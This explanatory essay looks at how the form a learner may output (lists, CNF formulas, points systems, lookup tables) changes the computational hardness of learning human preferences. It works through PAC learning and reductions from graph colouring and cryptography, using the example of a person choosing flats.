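# How the choice of hypothesis representation changes the hardness of learning human values

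## What it means for values to be hard to learn

Value learning aims to get a machine to infer what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour, so that it can act on the result. The alternative is to write the goal by hand, but small errors in the goal can lead to bad results once a capable system pursues it. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding version, in which a machine learns an explicit utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every possible course of events) from human behaviour and then maximises it.

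Whether human values can be learned depends partly on computation, because even with plenty of evidence, finding a rule that fits it may take longer than anyone could wait. Researchers in computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies such limits, have known since the 1980s that the difficulty can depend on the form the learner's answer must take. Some problems that are intractable when the learner must answer in one fixed form become easy when it may use a richer one. Nobody has settled what form a description of human values should take, so it matters whether each known difficulty comes from the values or from the form.

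Suppose Dana is looking for a flat. A program shows her listings one at a time, and she approves or rejects each. The program represents each flat as twenty yes/no features, such as whether it is on a quiet street, allows pets, is on the ground floor, or has a balcony. Dana has some rule in mind, or at least behaves as if she does, and the program has to learn it from her answers.

### A predictor, a utility function or a policy

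The most basic thing the program could produce is a preference predictor, a function that predicts which of two options a person will choose. Dana's approvals are the simplest case, since each one is a choice between a flat and continuing to look. A predictor doesn't have to be based on a utility function. If Dana picks flat A over B, B over C, and C over A, a predictor can reproduce the cycle, even though no assignment of numbers to the three flats can.

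A utility function gives each flat a number, higher for flats she likes better. A reward function is similar, but it scores states of the world or actions, on the assumption that an agent acts to maximize the total over time. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as opening a particular listing, booking a viewing or making an offer.

A machine can do different things with each of these outputs. *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that imitation learning, which copies a person's policy, can at best match human performance. With a utility function, a program that searches better than Dana could find her a flat she would never have come across. A predictor can sift listings for her. A program could also search for flats that the predictor marks as approved, but the results would then depend heavily on how the predictor behaves on flats unlike any she has seen.

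### Probably approximately correct learning

The standard way to define "learnable" precisely is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. This account follows Servedio's (2025) survey, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*.

Write a flat as a string x of n zeros and ones, and Dana's rule as a function f, with f(x) = 1 when she approves. Flats arrive at random from a distribution D, which the learner does not know. The learner sees some number of pairs (x, f(x)) and outputs a hypothesis h, its guess at the rule. The hypothesis is approximately correct if, for a fresh flat x from the same distribution,

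Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.

The learner must achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the error parameter and δ is the confidence parameter. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the program misjudges at most one flat in twenty in at least 99 runs out of 100. Neither parameter can be zero. Some kinds of flat are so rare that Dana may never see one, so the program must be allowed some error. It must also be allowed some chance of failure, because the listings she sees may happen to be wholly unrepresentative.

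The guarantee must hold for every distribution D and every rule f in the concept class, which is the set of functions assumed to contain the true rule. Some such assumption is necessary, because no learner could predict Dana's choices if she tossed a coin for each flat. An efficient learner must also keep its number of examples and its running time within a polynomial in n and 1/ε, meaning growth like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

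Suppose Dana's rule is a conjunction, a list of requirements such as "quiet street, and pets allowed, and not on the ground floor". Each feature is required, forbidden or ignored, so n features give 3ⁿ such rules. Valiant's elimination algorithm starts with a list of every possible requirement, including both "quiet" and "not quiet". Whenever Dana approves a flat, the algorithm strikes out each requirement that the flat fails. If she approves one flat with a balcony and another without, it strikes out both "no balcony" and "balcony", and the feature drops out of the rule. Her real requirements always stay on the list, because every flat she approves meets them. The final list therefore fits all her answers, and it can err only by rejecting flats she would have liked.

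Fitting past answers is enough, given sufficient data, and the reason is short. A hypothesis with error above ε agrees with any one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the learner chooses among |H| hypotheses, the chance that any bad one survives all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

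m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

For twenty features and the values of ε and δ above, about 530 flats suffice. Dana might tire before getting through that many, but the sample size is not what makes her values hard to learn.

### What the learner may output

The hypothesis class is the set of functions, in a given form, that the learner is allowed to output. It can differ from the concept class. In proper learning, the output must belong to the concept class, so if Dana's rule is a list of requirements, the learner must return a list of requirements. In improper learning, the output may be any function that a computer can evaluate quickly, such as a long formula, a weighted points system, or a neural network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) argues that this freedom is legitimate because a learner whose goal is low error on new cases doesn't need to recover the form that generated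 the labels. A larger hypothesis class increases |H| in the formula above, so the learner needs more examples, but learning can take much less computation. For rules that join three conjunctions with "or", proper learning is intractable under a standard assumption, while improper learning takes polynomial time.

Size-limited learning falls between these. The output may take any form but must not exceed a set length. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) uses "semi-proper" for a slightly different arrangement, in which the output comes from a restricted class that contains the concept class, such as circuits polynomially larger than the true one.

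The size allowed for a hypothesis can change how hard it is to learn, even when its form stays fixed. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes/no questions ending in "approve" or "reject". *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) compares two tasks for a rule over n features that some tree with s endpoints captures. If the learner must return a tree of exactly that size, the best known algorithm takes time exponential in n. If the tree may be larger, a classic algorithm needs only about n^(log s) steps and returns a tree with up to about that many endpoints. For n = 100 and s = 32, ignoring constants, the first algorithm takes about 10³⁰ steps and the second about 10¹⁰.

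Even improper learning requires an output that is quick to evaluate. Without this requirement, the program could just store Dana's answers and output the instruction "when a new flat comes up, search every possible rule for one that fits the stored answers, and reply as that rule would". Learning would take almost no time, but each prediction might take centuries. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) describes this trick as "offloading all the computation to the hypothesis" and notes that it would make every concept class efficiently learnable. Servedio's survey rules this out by counting a learner as running in time t only if its hypotheses also take at most time t to evaluate.

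So far we have assumed the realisable case, in which some function in the concept class fits the data without error. People's answers rarely meet this condition. Dana may reject a flat because of a smell in the stairwell, which is not among the twenty features, and later approve another flat with an identical description. No function of the features can match both answers. The agnostic case drops the assumption and requires only that the learner return a hypothesis with error at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the lowest error that any function in the concept class achieves. In the realisable case, OPT = 0.

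This change can make learning much harder. A points system, which is about the simplest model of someone weighing things up, adds up a weight for each feature and approves the flat if the total is high enough. If a points system fits all of Dana's answers, a learner can find one in polynomial time. But if the best system fits only 99% of them, then assuming P ≠ NP (explained below), no polynomial-time algorithm can be relied on to find a points system that gets even 51% right, according to results that Servedio collects. This applies only to algorithms that must output a points system, so it leaves open whether another kind of predictor would do better.

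### Too few examples, too much computing, or no single answer

When someone calls values hard to learn, they may mean any of three different things.

Values may be hard to learn because the evidence is too scarce. But the formula for m shows that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so even very rich classes of rules need surprisingly little data.

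Learning can also be hard because the computation takes too long, even when there are enough examples. Suppose Dana's rule could be anything that a circuit of 1,000 AND, OR and NOT gates can compute from twenty features. There are at most about 10^6,494 such circuits. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of that number, so around 300,000 are enough for any circuit that fits them to be probably approximately correct. A letting website could collect that many approvals, though from many people rather than Dana alone. But the guarantee applies only once the learner has found a circuit that fits, and searching through 10^6,494 candidates is infeasible. More generally, Servedio notes that the class of all polynomial-size circuits can be learned from polynomially many examples, but the obvious learner takes exponential time. There is probably no efficient learner, since cryptographic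 assumptions imply that no algorithm can learn this class efficiently, whatever form its output takes.

The number of candidates alone doesn't make the problem hard. There are about 3.5 billion conjunctions over twenty features, but their structure lets the elimination algorithm find a good one in a single pass over the examples, without checking the rest. No such shortcut is known for general circuits.

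Finally, values can be hard to learn because no amount of data or computing power can single out an answer. This is a failure of identifiability. Suppose every quiet flat in Dana's city allows pets. Then "quiet" and "quiet, and pets allowed" agree on every listing she will ever see, so more listings will not separate them. Doubling all her utilities would also leave her choices unchanged, so her choices cannot determine the scale of those utilities. *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes unlimited computing power and data to set practical difficulties aside, but readers press the worry in the comments that a person's values may be underdetermined even then.

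This last obstacle doesn't matter in PAC learning, where a hypothesis is tested on fresh cases from the same distribution as the examples. Either of Dana's two candidate rules works on those cases. The rules give different answers only if the program is used in another city, where some quiet flats ban pets. So with the same data and the same computer, a predictor for familiar options can succeed where a utility function meant to guide action in unfamiliar ones fails. A richer output form can reduce the computing time needed, but it may require more examples, and it adds no information to the data.

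### What "intractable" rests on

Complexity theorists sort problems by how running time grows with problem size. P is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

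A reduction is a quick translation of one problem into another whose answer gives the answer to the first. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all of NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time by an algorithm that makes random choices, never outputs yes when the correct answer is no, and outputs yes at least half the time when the correct answer is yes.

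Hardness proofs for proper learning usually work by reduction. They start from a problem in NP, such as colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match. The map is translated into an invented set of flats, each approved or rejected, such that a rule of the required form fits all of them exactly when a colouring exists. The supposed efficient learner is then run on random draws from this set, with ε too small to allow even one mistake. It will probably return a rule that fits if a colouring exists, and cannot return one otherwise. Checking whether its rule fits every flat therefore solves the colouring problem. Because the draws are random, this shows that no efficient learner exists unless RP = NP.

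The argument depends on restricting the form of the learner's output. A learner free to answer in another form might fit the invented answers even if the map has no colouring, so its success would not show whether a colouring exists. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) remarks that this flexibility makes standard reductions from NP-hard problems difficult to apply. Theorists therefore distinguish representation-dependent hardness, where learning is intractable for learners restricted to a named form of output, from representation-independent hardness, where it is intractable even for learners that may use any output that is quick to evaluate.

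Both kinds rest on something unproved. If P = NP, a computer could quickly find a fitting hypothesis in any reasonable class, and by the counting argument above that hypothesis would be good enough. Any unconditional proof that such a class is intractable to learn would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which is still an open question as of December 2026. Most specialists expect P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons: long effort has produced no fast algorithm for any of the hardest problems in NP, and a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all of them, which seems too much to hope for. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, after an algebraic analogue of the conjecture was proved in November 2026.

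Stronger assumptions are riskier. The exponential time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Many theorists relied on it, including Cavalar and colleagues in July 2026. In October OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic followed with another. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, this does not make results derived from the hypothesis false. But they have lost their support, which is nearly as bad for a hardness theorem. The refutation does not affect the conjecture that P ≠ NP, because the new 3-SAT algorithm still takes more than polynomial time.

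Blanc and colleagues showed that more data can reduce the computing time needed to learn. They built a class of rules in which each rule hides a puzzle and an encoded solution. One informative example reveals the puzzle, which a learner with unlimited time can solve to learn the rule. Further examples reveal the solution piece by piece, so a learner with enough of them doesn't have to solve the puzzle. Learning is fast with a number of examples proportional to n, but assuming only that RP ≠ NP, no fixed number is enough to make it fast, whatever form the output takes. For classes like this one, learning may take too much computing only because the learner has too little data.

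These theorems also concern the worst case. A PAC learner must succeed on every rule in the class and every distribution of options, so a hardness proof needs only one bad combination. Fortnow allows in his post that P ≠ NP could coexist with "neural nets that work just fine on the problems we actually care about". The distribution alone can make learning much easier or harder. For rules that join polynomially many conjunctions with "or", the best known general algorithm takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of n, but if every combination of features is equally likely, Servedio reports one that takes only about n^(log n) steps for a fixed error. Real listings are not uniformly random, and whether they are closer to the uniform case or to the worst one is an empirical question about flats and Dana.

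## When a richer output makes a hard problem easy

Dana might take a quiet flat that allows pets, a flat with a balcony and a lift, or a ground-floor flat with a garden. Her rule is to accept any flat that meets every condition on at least one of these three lists. Logicians call such a rule a 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula. Each list is a term, and each condition is a literal, meaning a feature or its negation.

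The elimination algorithm learns a single list in one pass over the examples. In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, Pitt and Valiant (1988) proved that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can learn three lists if it must also answer with three lists. They also showed that an efficient algorithm exists if the answer may take another form.

### Three lists and three colours

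A graph is a set of points with edges joining some pairs of them. The 3-colouring problem, which is NP-hard, is to decide whether the points can be coloured with three colours so that every edge joins points of different colours. Pitt and Valiant worked from a more general colouring problem, which also covers rules with only two lists. Ordinary 3-colouring is enough for rules with three lists, and two sets of lecture notes use it to give the proof for that case, Juba and Lu's *Lecture 5* (2015) and Sharan and Wen's *Intractability of learning 3-DNF* (2021).

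The proof turns a graph into a set of invented flats, with one feature for each vertex. Each vertex i becomes a flat labelled approved that has every feature except i. Each edge between i and j becomes a flat labelled rejected that has every feature except i and j.

If the graph has a 3-colouring, three lists fit these labels, one for each colour. The red list requires every feature whose vertex is not red, and the blue and green lists follow the same rule. The flat that lacks only feature i meets the list for i's colour, because that list does not require i. If an edge joins i and j, the flat that lacks both features fails all three lists, because i and j have different colours and so every list requires at least one of them.

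Conversely, suppose three lists fit the labels. Colour each vertex i according to a list that accepts the flat lacking only i. If an edge joined two vertices i and j of the same colour, one list would accept both the flat lacking only i and the flat lacking only j. That list cannot require feature i, which the first flat lacks, or forbid it, since the second flat has it. The same goes for j. So the list ignores both features and also accepts the flat lacking only i and j. But that flat is labelled "rejected", which contradicts the assumption that the lists fit.

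A learner that reliably found three fitting lists whenever they exist would therefore solve 3-colouring.

The complete graph on four vertices has an edge between every pair. With quiet, pets, balcony and lift as the four features, the translation gives four approved flats, each lacking one feature, and six rejected flats, each lacking two. The graph needs four colours, so no three lists can fit these flats. With only three lists, two of the approved flats would have to share one. That list could not require either of the features they lack, so it would also accept the flat lacking both, which Dana rejected.

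Yet the pattern in her answers is simple. She puts up with one missing feature but never with two. Writing x₁ to x₄ for the features, this formula fits all ten answers:

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₄) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₄) and (x₃ or x₄).

An approved flat lacks one feature, so it still has at least one from every pair. A rejected flat lacks both features of some pair, so it fails the bracket for that pair.

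The same recipe works for any graph. A formula with one bracket (xᵢ or xⱼ) for each edge fits all the labels, whether or not the graph has a 3-colouring. A learner that can output such a formula can say which flats Dana would approve without working out whether the approved flats can be sorted into three groups, each with a single list that accepts the whole group and none of the rejected flats. All the difficulty of colouring lies in that sorting.

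If we delete Dana's rejection of the flat that lacks both balcony and lift, three lists fit the remaining answers: "pets, balcony and lift", "quiet, balcony and lift", and "quiet and pets". So one rejection can determine whether any three lists fit, while the formula with six brackets fits in either case.

### Learning by deleting clauses

The formula with six brackets is in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which joins clauses with "and", where each clause joins literals with "or". A 3-CNF formula has at most three literals in each clause.

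Every rule made of three lists has an equivalent 3-CNF, with one clause for each way of picking one condition from each list. Each clause joins its three conditions with "or". A flat that meets every condition on one list passes every clause, because each clause includes a condition from that list. If a flat fails all three lists, it fails the clause made by picking a condition it fails from each list. Dana's lists have two conditions each, so her rule becomes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 clauses, starting with "quiet or balcony or ground floor".

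Pitt and Valiant credit R. Boppana with the observation that this makes three lists learnable, using an algorithm Valiant had already published for CNF formulas:

1. Write down every clause of three literals.
2. For each flat that Dana approves, delete every clause that the flat violates.
3. Output all the remaining clauses, joined with "and".

This is the same elimination algorithm, applied to clauses instead of single requirements. With n features there are at most (2n)³ clauses, which is 64,000 for Dana's twenty features, so checking them all against each approved flat is quick.

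In the realisable case, the output never approves a flat that Dana's rule rejects. Every flat she approves passes all the clauses of her own rule, so the algorithm never deletes those clauses. The output contains all of them, and usually some extra ones that happened to hold for every approved flat so far, such as "pets or lift or south-facing". The only possible error is that an extra clause rejects a flat she would have liked, and more examples make that rarer.

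Pitt and Valiant call this learning with no false positives, and suggest it for applications where a mistake in one direction would be catastrophic. The guarantee matters more when a program uses the learned rule to choose actions than when it only makes predictions. But the guarantee is fragile, because if Dana once clicks "approve" by accident, the algorithm may delete a clause of her real rule, and it has no step to restore it.

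Having the CNF does not give the learner the three lists. If an efficient procedure could turn any accurate 3-CNF for Dana's choices back into three equally accurate lists, running it after clause deletion would give an efficient proper learner, and RP would equal NP. So a program may predict her approvals very well and still have no feasible way to state her rule in the form she uses.

### The price in examples

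The 3-CNF class is much larger than the class of three-list rules, so the formula for m from PAC learning demands more examples. Take 10 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. There are 3¹⁰ possible lists, so there are at most (3¹⁰)³ = 3³⁰ rules with three lists, and

m = 10 × (30 ln 3 + ln 20) ≈ 360.

For 3-CNF, the usual count gives (2 × 10)³ = 8,000 possible clauses. The output may include or omit each one, so there are at most 2^8,000 formulas, which gives m ≈ 55,500.

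The second figure is far too high for so few features. Ten yes/no features describe only 1,024 different flats, so there are only 2^1,024 possible rules, and the same formula gives about 7,100 examples for a learner that may output any of them. The count of 8,000 includes reorderings of the same clause and clauses that repeat a feature. Only 960 clauses name three different features, and these are enough to express every 3-CNF.

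| What the learner may output | Number of hypotheses, at most | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Three lists | 3³⁰ | 360 |
| 3-CNF, counting 8,000 clauses | 2^8,000 | 55,482 |
| 3-CNF, counting 960 clauses | 2^960 | 6,685 |
| Any rule on 10 features | 2^1,024 | 7,128 |

With the better count, learning 3-CNF at 10 features takes about nineteen times as many examples as learning three lists, which saves almost nothing compared with allowing any rule. At 100 features, three lists need about 3,300 examples and 3-CNF about 9 million, while a learner that considered every possible rule would need around 10³¹.

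All these numbers are upper bounds. With that many examples, any hypothesis that fits them is guaranteed to be good enough, but a learner might do well with far fewer. A learner that must handle every 3-CNF target does need a number of examples that grows about as fast as n³. Servedio points out that no such limit applies when the target is a few lists, so an algorithm that is fast and needs few examples is still conceivable, though four decades of work have not produced one.

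The richer output is also harder to read. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) uses this example to show that requiring a rule people can understand may make a feasible learning problem infeasible. Dana could check three short lists against her own sense of what she wants, but she could hardly check several hundred clauses, many of which are there only because no approved flat has violated them yet.

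### Weights and products

Pitt and Valiant proved a similar hardness result for Boolean threshold functions, which are rules that count features. Such a rule might approve a flat if it has at least five of a certain twelve features. A proper learner has to find which features the rule counts and how many it requires. They showed that this is intractable unless RP = NP, by a reduction from the problem of finding zeros and ones that satisfy a set of linear inequalities.

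The difficulty disappears if the learner may give each feature any real number as its weight. Theorists call the resulting points system a halfspace or linear threshold function. Each of Dana's answers becomes a linear inequality. The weights of an approved flat's features must add up to at least the cutoff, and the weights of a rejected flat's features must add up to less. Linear programming can find weights that satisfy all these inequalities in polynomial time.

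Suppose Dana approves a flat with only quiet and a flat with only a lift and a balcony, but rejects flats with only a lift or only a balcony. No counting rule fits these answers, because accepting the lift and balcony together but neither alone requires counting both and setting the cutoff at two, which quiet alone cannot reach. A weighted rule with a weight of 2 for quiet, 1 for each of the others, and a cutoff of 2 fits all four answers.

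Here the richer output requires few extra examples. The weights can take infinitely many real values, so the learner cannot use ln|H|. Servedio explains that the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces it. This is the size of the largest set of options that the class can label in every possible way. For points systems on n features, the VC dimension is n + 1, so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to n, as it does for counting rules.

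Replacing zeros and ones with real numbers is the simplest example of a convex relaxation. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Algorithms can often search a convex set by moving steadily towards a solution, but they may have to try a great many points when the points are separate.

Points systems become much more expressive if the learner first adds new features computed from the old ones, which is called feature expansion. Clause deletion is an example, since it treats each clause as a new yes/no feature and then learns a single list of these features. Products of features are another common choice. Ghoshal and Saket (2019) note in *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* that products are enough for rules made of a few lists.

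We can count the conditions a flat fails on each of Dana's three lists and multiply the three counts. If the flat meets every condition on any one list, that list's count is zero and so is the product. Otherwise the product is at least 1. So Dana's rule approves a flat exactly when the product is below one half. Each count is a weighted sum of features, so the product of the three counts is a weighted sum of products of up to three features. With 10 features there are 176 such products, including the constant, and linear programming can find weights for them. Unlike clause deletion, this method may wrongly approve some flats and wrongly reject others.

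If each product can combine up to d of the n features, the number of products grows as n^d. Kernel methods compute how similar two flats are in the expanded description without writing out all the products. For products of up to d features, they can compute this similarity as (1 + x·z)^d, where x·z is the number of features that flats x and z share. This saves computing time, but the learner must still determine as many weights from the data as before, unless it also restricts their size.

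Feature expansion gives the fastest known general method even for rules with many lists. Klivans and Servedio proved that a points system over products of roughly n^(1/3) features can express any rule with polynomially many lists. This leads to an algorithm whose running time is exponential in about the cube root of n. For learners that must answer with lists, the algorithm in *The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes* (Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues, 2007) takes time exponential in about the square root of n, even though it may return many more lists than the true rule has. At n = 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors, the exponent is about 10 for the points system and 32 for lists.

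Relaxation can also help when Dana's answers are noisy. Finding the weights that make the fewest mistakes is hard because a mistake is all or nothing. L₁ regression instead minimises the total distance between each flat's score and its label, which linear programming can do. Servedio reports that Kalai and colleagues used L₁ regression to learn, in the agnostic case, every class of rules that sums of small products approximate well. But their guarantee assumes that every combination of features is equally likely.

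### Lookup tables and extra data

The richest output is a lookup table with a separate entry for every option. With 100 binary features, it would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries. But if there are few enough options, a table can avoid a hard problem completely.

The blog post *Computational Complexity of Binary Classification* gives an example that its author found with help from the language model GPT-5.5 Pro. The options are all the clauses of three literals over n variables, so there are only about n³ of them. Each rule in the concept class corresponds to one way of setting the variables to true or false, and it approves the clauses that this setting makes true. If a proper learner is given a set of clauses all labelled "approved", it has to find a setting that makes them all true, which is the NP-hard problem 3-SAT. An improper learner can instead record the most common label for each clause in a table.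 This works even in the agnostic case, where clause deletion fails.

*More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) had already used a table of this kind on a more natural problem. Suppose each advert mentions at most three of n possible features, each as present or absent. Dana judges adverts with a points system, but not always consistently, so the learner is in the agnostic case. With unlimited computing, about n/ε² examples are enough. With about n³/ε² examples, the learner can fill in a table of all possible adverts. The paper also gives a better efficient algorithm that needs only about n²/ε². For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, these come to 100 thousand, 100 billion and 100 million examples respectively.

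They also proved that no efficient algorithm can learn from only about n/ε² examples, whatever form its output takes. So in this problem, extra data makes faster learning possible. Blanc and colleagues proved something similar for rules that hide a puzzle, but this result applies to ordinary points systems of the kind a person might use.

The lower bound depends on Uriel Feige's 2002 conjecture that no efficient algorithm can reliably recognise that a random 3-CNF formula with many clauses per variable is far from satisfiable. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP.

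### When a little more freedom does not help

Keeping the output as lists but allowing more of them often does not make the problem tractable. Pitt and Valiant showed that, for k of four or more, rules with k lists remain intractable for a learner that may use up to 2k − 3 lists. Alekhnovich and colleagues showed that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can learn even two-list rules if its output is limited to a constant number of lists, meaning one that does not grow with the number of features. Allowing a thousand lists would therefore not help in general.

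Their proof uses the same kind of translation from colouring, with each extra list corresponding to an extra colour. It relies on a theorem of Dinur and colleagues about a version of colouring where each constraint forbids a group of three vertices from all having the same colour. In this version, finding a colouring with any constant number of colours is NP-hard, even when two colours would suffice. Allowing the learner more lists therefore makes its colouring problem easier but still too hard, while a learner that outputs a CNF does not have to solve a colouring problem.

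Switching from lists to points systems is not always enough either. Ghoshal and Saket studied learners that can output any combination of a constant number of points systems. They proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish data that two lists fit perfectly from data on which every such combination is right barely more than half the time. So unless RP = NP, no efficient learner with this kind of output can be relied on to reach even 51% accuracy. Yet a single points system over products of two features can fit any two-list rule, by the multiplication argument above. Valiant's CNF also succeeds. It is a combination of points systems too, since each clause is a simple points system, but the number of clauses may grow with the number of features.

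A richer output form helps only if it includes a fitting answer that the learner can find quickly. By Pitt and Valiant's definitions, enlarging the hypothesis class can never make a fixed concept class harder to learn, because the learner may ignore the additions. Rules with k lists are intractable for a proper learner when k is two or more. But if we combine them with all k-CNF formulas in one class, the larger class can be learned properly, because the learner can always answer with a k-CNF formula.

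Accepting a rough rule may not make the problem easier. Suppose a program only has to find one list that covers at least half of the flats Dana approves and almost none of those she rejects. Pitt and Valiant proved that this is intractable unless RP = NP, even when such a list exists and some longer rule made of lists fits all her answers. The same holds for any other fixed fraction.

When the data is noisy, some richer outputs no longer make the problem easy. In Ghoshal and Saket's construction, a single list can fit all but a tiny fraction of the data that two lists fit perfectly. So even if Dana follows one simple list 99% of the time, a learner limited to a constant number of points systems may do little better than guessing. Khot and Saket had earlier proved the same for CNF formulas with short clauses, which are what clause deletion produces. Ghoshal and Saket left open whether points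 systems over products of features could do better. Ruling out every output that can be evaluated quickly would take a different kind of proof.

A program might instead ask Dana about flats it invents. Servedio reports a result by Feldman that, even with such questions, proper learning of rules with polynomially many lists remains intractable unless RP = NP. Questions do help when the output is freer. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) gives an algorithm that can ask about invented flats, and can also propose a whole rule and receive a counterexample if the rule is wrong. Its running time grows with the number of lists k as roughly 2^√k, compared with 2^k for earlier methods. For 100 lists, ignoring logarithmic factors, this lowers the figure from about 10³⁰ to about a thousand. The algorithm relies on points systems over products of features.

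### When a richer output saves examples

For yes/no rules, a richer output can reduce the computation needed, but it cannot make a class that needs too many examples learnable from few. *Computational Complexity of Binary Classification* notes that, with unlimited computation, proper and improper learners succeed with polynomially many examples on exactly the same classes. This is no longer true when there are more than two possible answers.

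Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz gave an example in 2014 that can be adapted to flats. Each rule picks out a set A containing half of all possible flats. For a flat in A, the answer is the full name of the set, which reveals the rule, and for any other flat the answer is "none". Suppose a learner has seen 30 flats and every answer was "none". An improper learner can output "none" for every flat. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this is good enough, because if more than a tenth of the listings were in A, a sample of 30 would probably have included one of them. A proper learner has to choose a particular set containing half of all flats. If the listings all come from outside A, it has almost no information about which half to choose, and it will get about half of the listings wrong. The number of examples it needs grows with the number of possible flats, while the improper learner needs 30 however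 many flats there are.

A richer output also helps in adversarially robust learning, where the learner's answer must stay correct when an opponent slightly changes the option, as a landlord might by rewording an advert. Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved in 2019 that improper learners can robustly learn any class with finite VC dimension from a finite number of examples, but for some of these classes no proper learner can do so, however many examples it gets.

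## Hardness that remains whatever the output

The proof that three lists are hard to learn fails if the learner may answer with a CNF formula, because all the difficulty was in expressing the answer as lists. To show that no form of output helps, theorists need rules that are hard to predict. Cryptography supplies them, since a cipher is useful only if outsiders cannot predict what it does. Each of these results assumes that some other problem is hard, and most assume more than P ≠ NP.

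### Rules that pass for random

Suppose Dana's rule depended on a secret key, a string s of n zeros and ones. There are 2ⁿ keys, so at most 2ⁿ such rules, out of the 2^(2ⁿ) possible ways of labelling every flat. The rules form a pseudorandom function family if each is quick to compute with the key, but no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a rule with a random key from a labelling made by tossing a coin for each flat. This must hold even if the algorithm can query the label of any flat.

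Valiant pointed out in 1984 that no efficient algorithm can learn such a family, and Servedio sets out the argument. If an efficient learner existed, we could run it on labels from an unknown function and test its hypothesis on a few hundred fresh flats. The hypothesis would get nearly all of them right if the labels came from a rule with a key, but only about half if they came from coin tosses, because the learner's examples would then contain no information about flats it had not seen. We could therefore quickly distinguish a rule with a key from coin tosses, which contradicts the definition.

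This test uses only the hypothesis's answers, so a formula, a neural network or any other output that can be evaluated quickly fails equally. Evenly distributed flats don't help either, nor does letting the learner ask about flats it invents.

The learner has enough data, since the formula for m gives only about 1,900 examples for a 128-bit key at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. But the learner would have to find a key that fits them among about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys.

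A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. If any one-way functions exist, then pseudorandom functions do too, so no efficient algorithm can learn the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Under the stronger assumption that certain large numbers are hard to factor, Naor and Reingold showed that five layers of majority gates are enough to compute pseudorandom functions. A majority gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1, so it is a points system with equal weights.

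Dana can apply her values quickly, but this doesn't mean that a program can learn them. A pseudorandom function is also quick to apply for anyone who holds the key, yet it is hard to learn from examples. There is no particular reason to think that people's tastes contain anything like a key, but assuming only that Dana's rule is a small circuit is too weak to guarantee that a program can learn it. A guarantee needs a further assumption about her rule or about the flats she sees.

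### Learning to decrypt

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant extended this kind of hardness to simpler rules by using public-key ciphers, which let anyone encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret decrypt it. Servedio explains their argument with a version of the RSA cipher:

1. Alice picks two large primes p and q, each of which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. She publishes N = pq and keeps p and q secret.
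2. To send her a number x, Bob computes y = x³ mod N, the remainder when x³ is divided by N.
3. Alice recovers x as y^d mod N, where d = (2(p − 1)(q − 1) + 1)/3. She can compute d because she knows p and q.
4. Eve, an eavesdropper who knows only N, picks random numbers x and encrypts them herself. Each pair (y, x) is a labelled example of the decryption function, with y as the option and x as the correct answer. She can make as many as she likes.
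5. Eve gives these pairs to a learner. If it succeeds, its hypothesis decrypts most messages, and she has broken the cipher.

Suppose p = 5 and q = 11, though primes used in practice have hundreds of digits. Then N is 55 and d is 27. Eve might pick x = 7. Since 7³ = 343 leaves remainder 13 when divided by 55, her example is (13, 7), and Alice would confirm that 13²⁷ mod 55 = 7.

The answers are numbers, but Eve can learn each binary digit of x as a separate yes/no rule. Encryption matches messages with ciphertexts one to one, so random messages give random ciphertexts, and her examples follow the right distribution. She doesn't need the exponent d itself, because any hypothesis that decrypts will do. If no efficient algorithm can compute cube roots modulo N, no efficient learner can succeed, whatever form its output takes.

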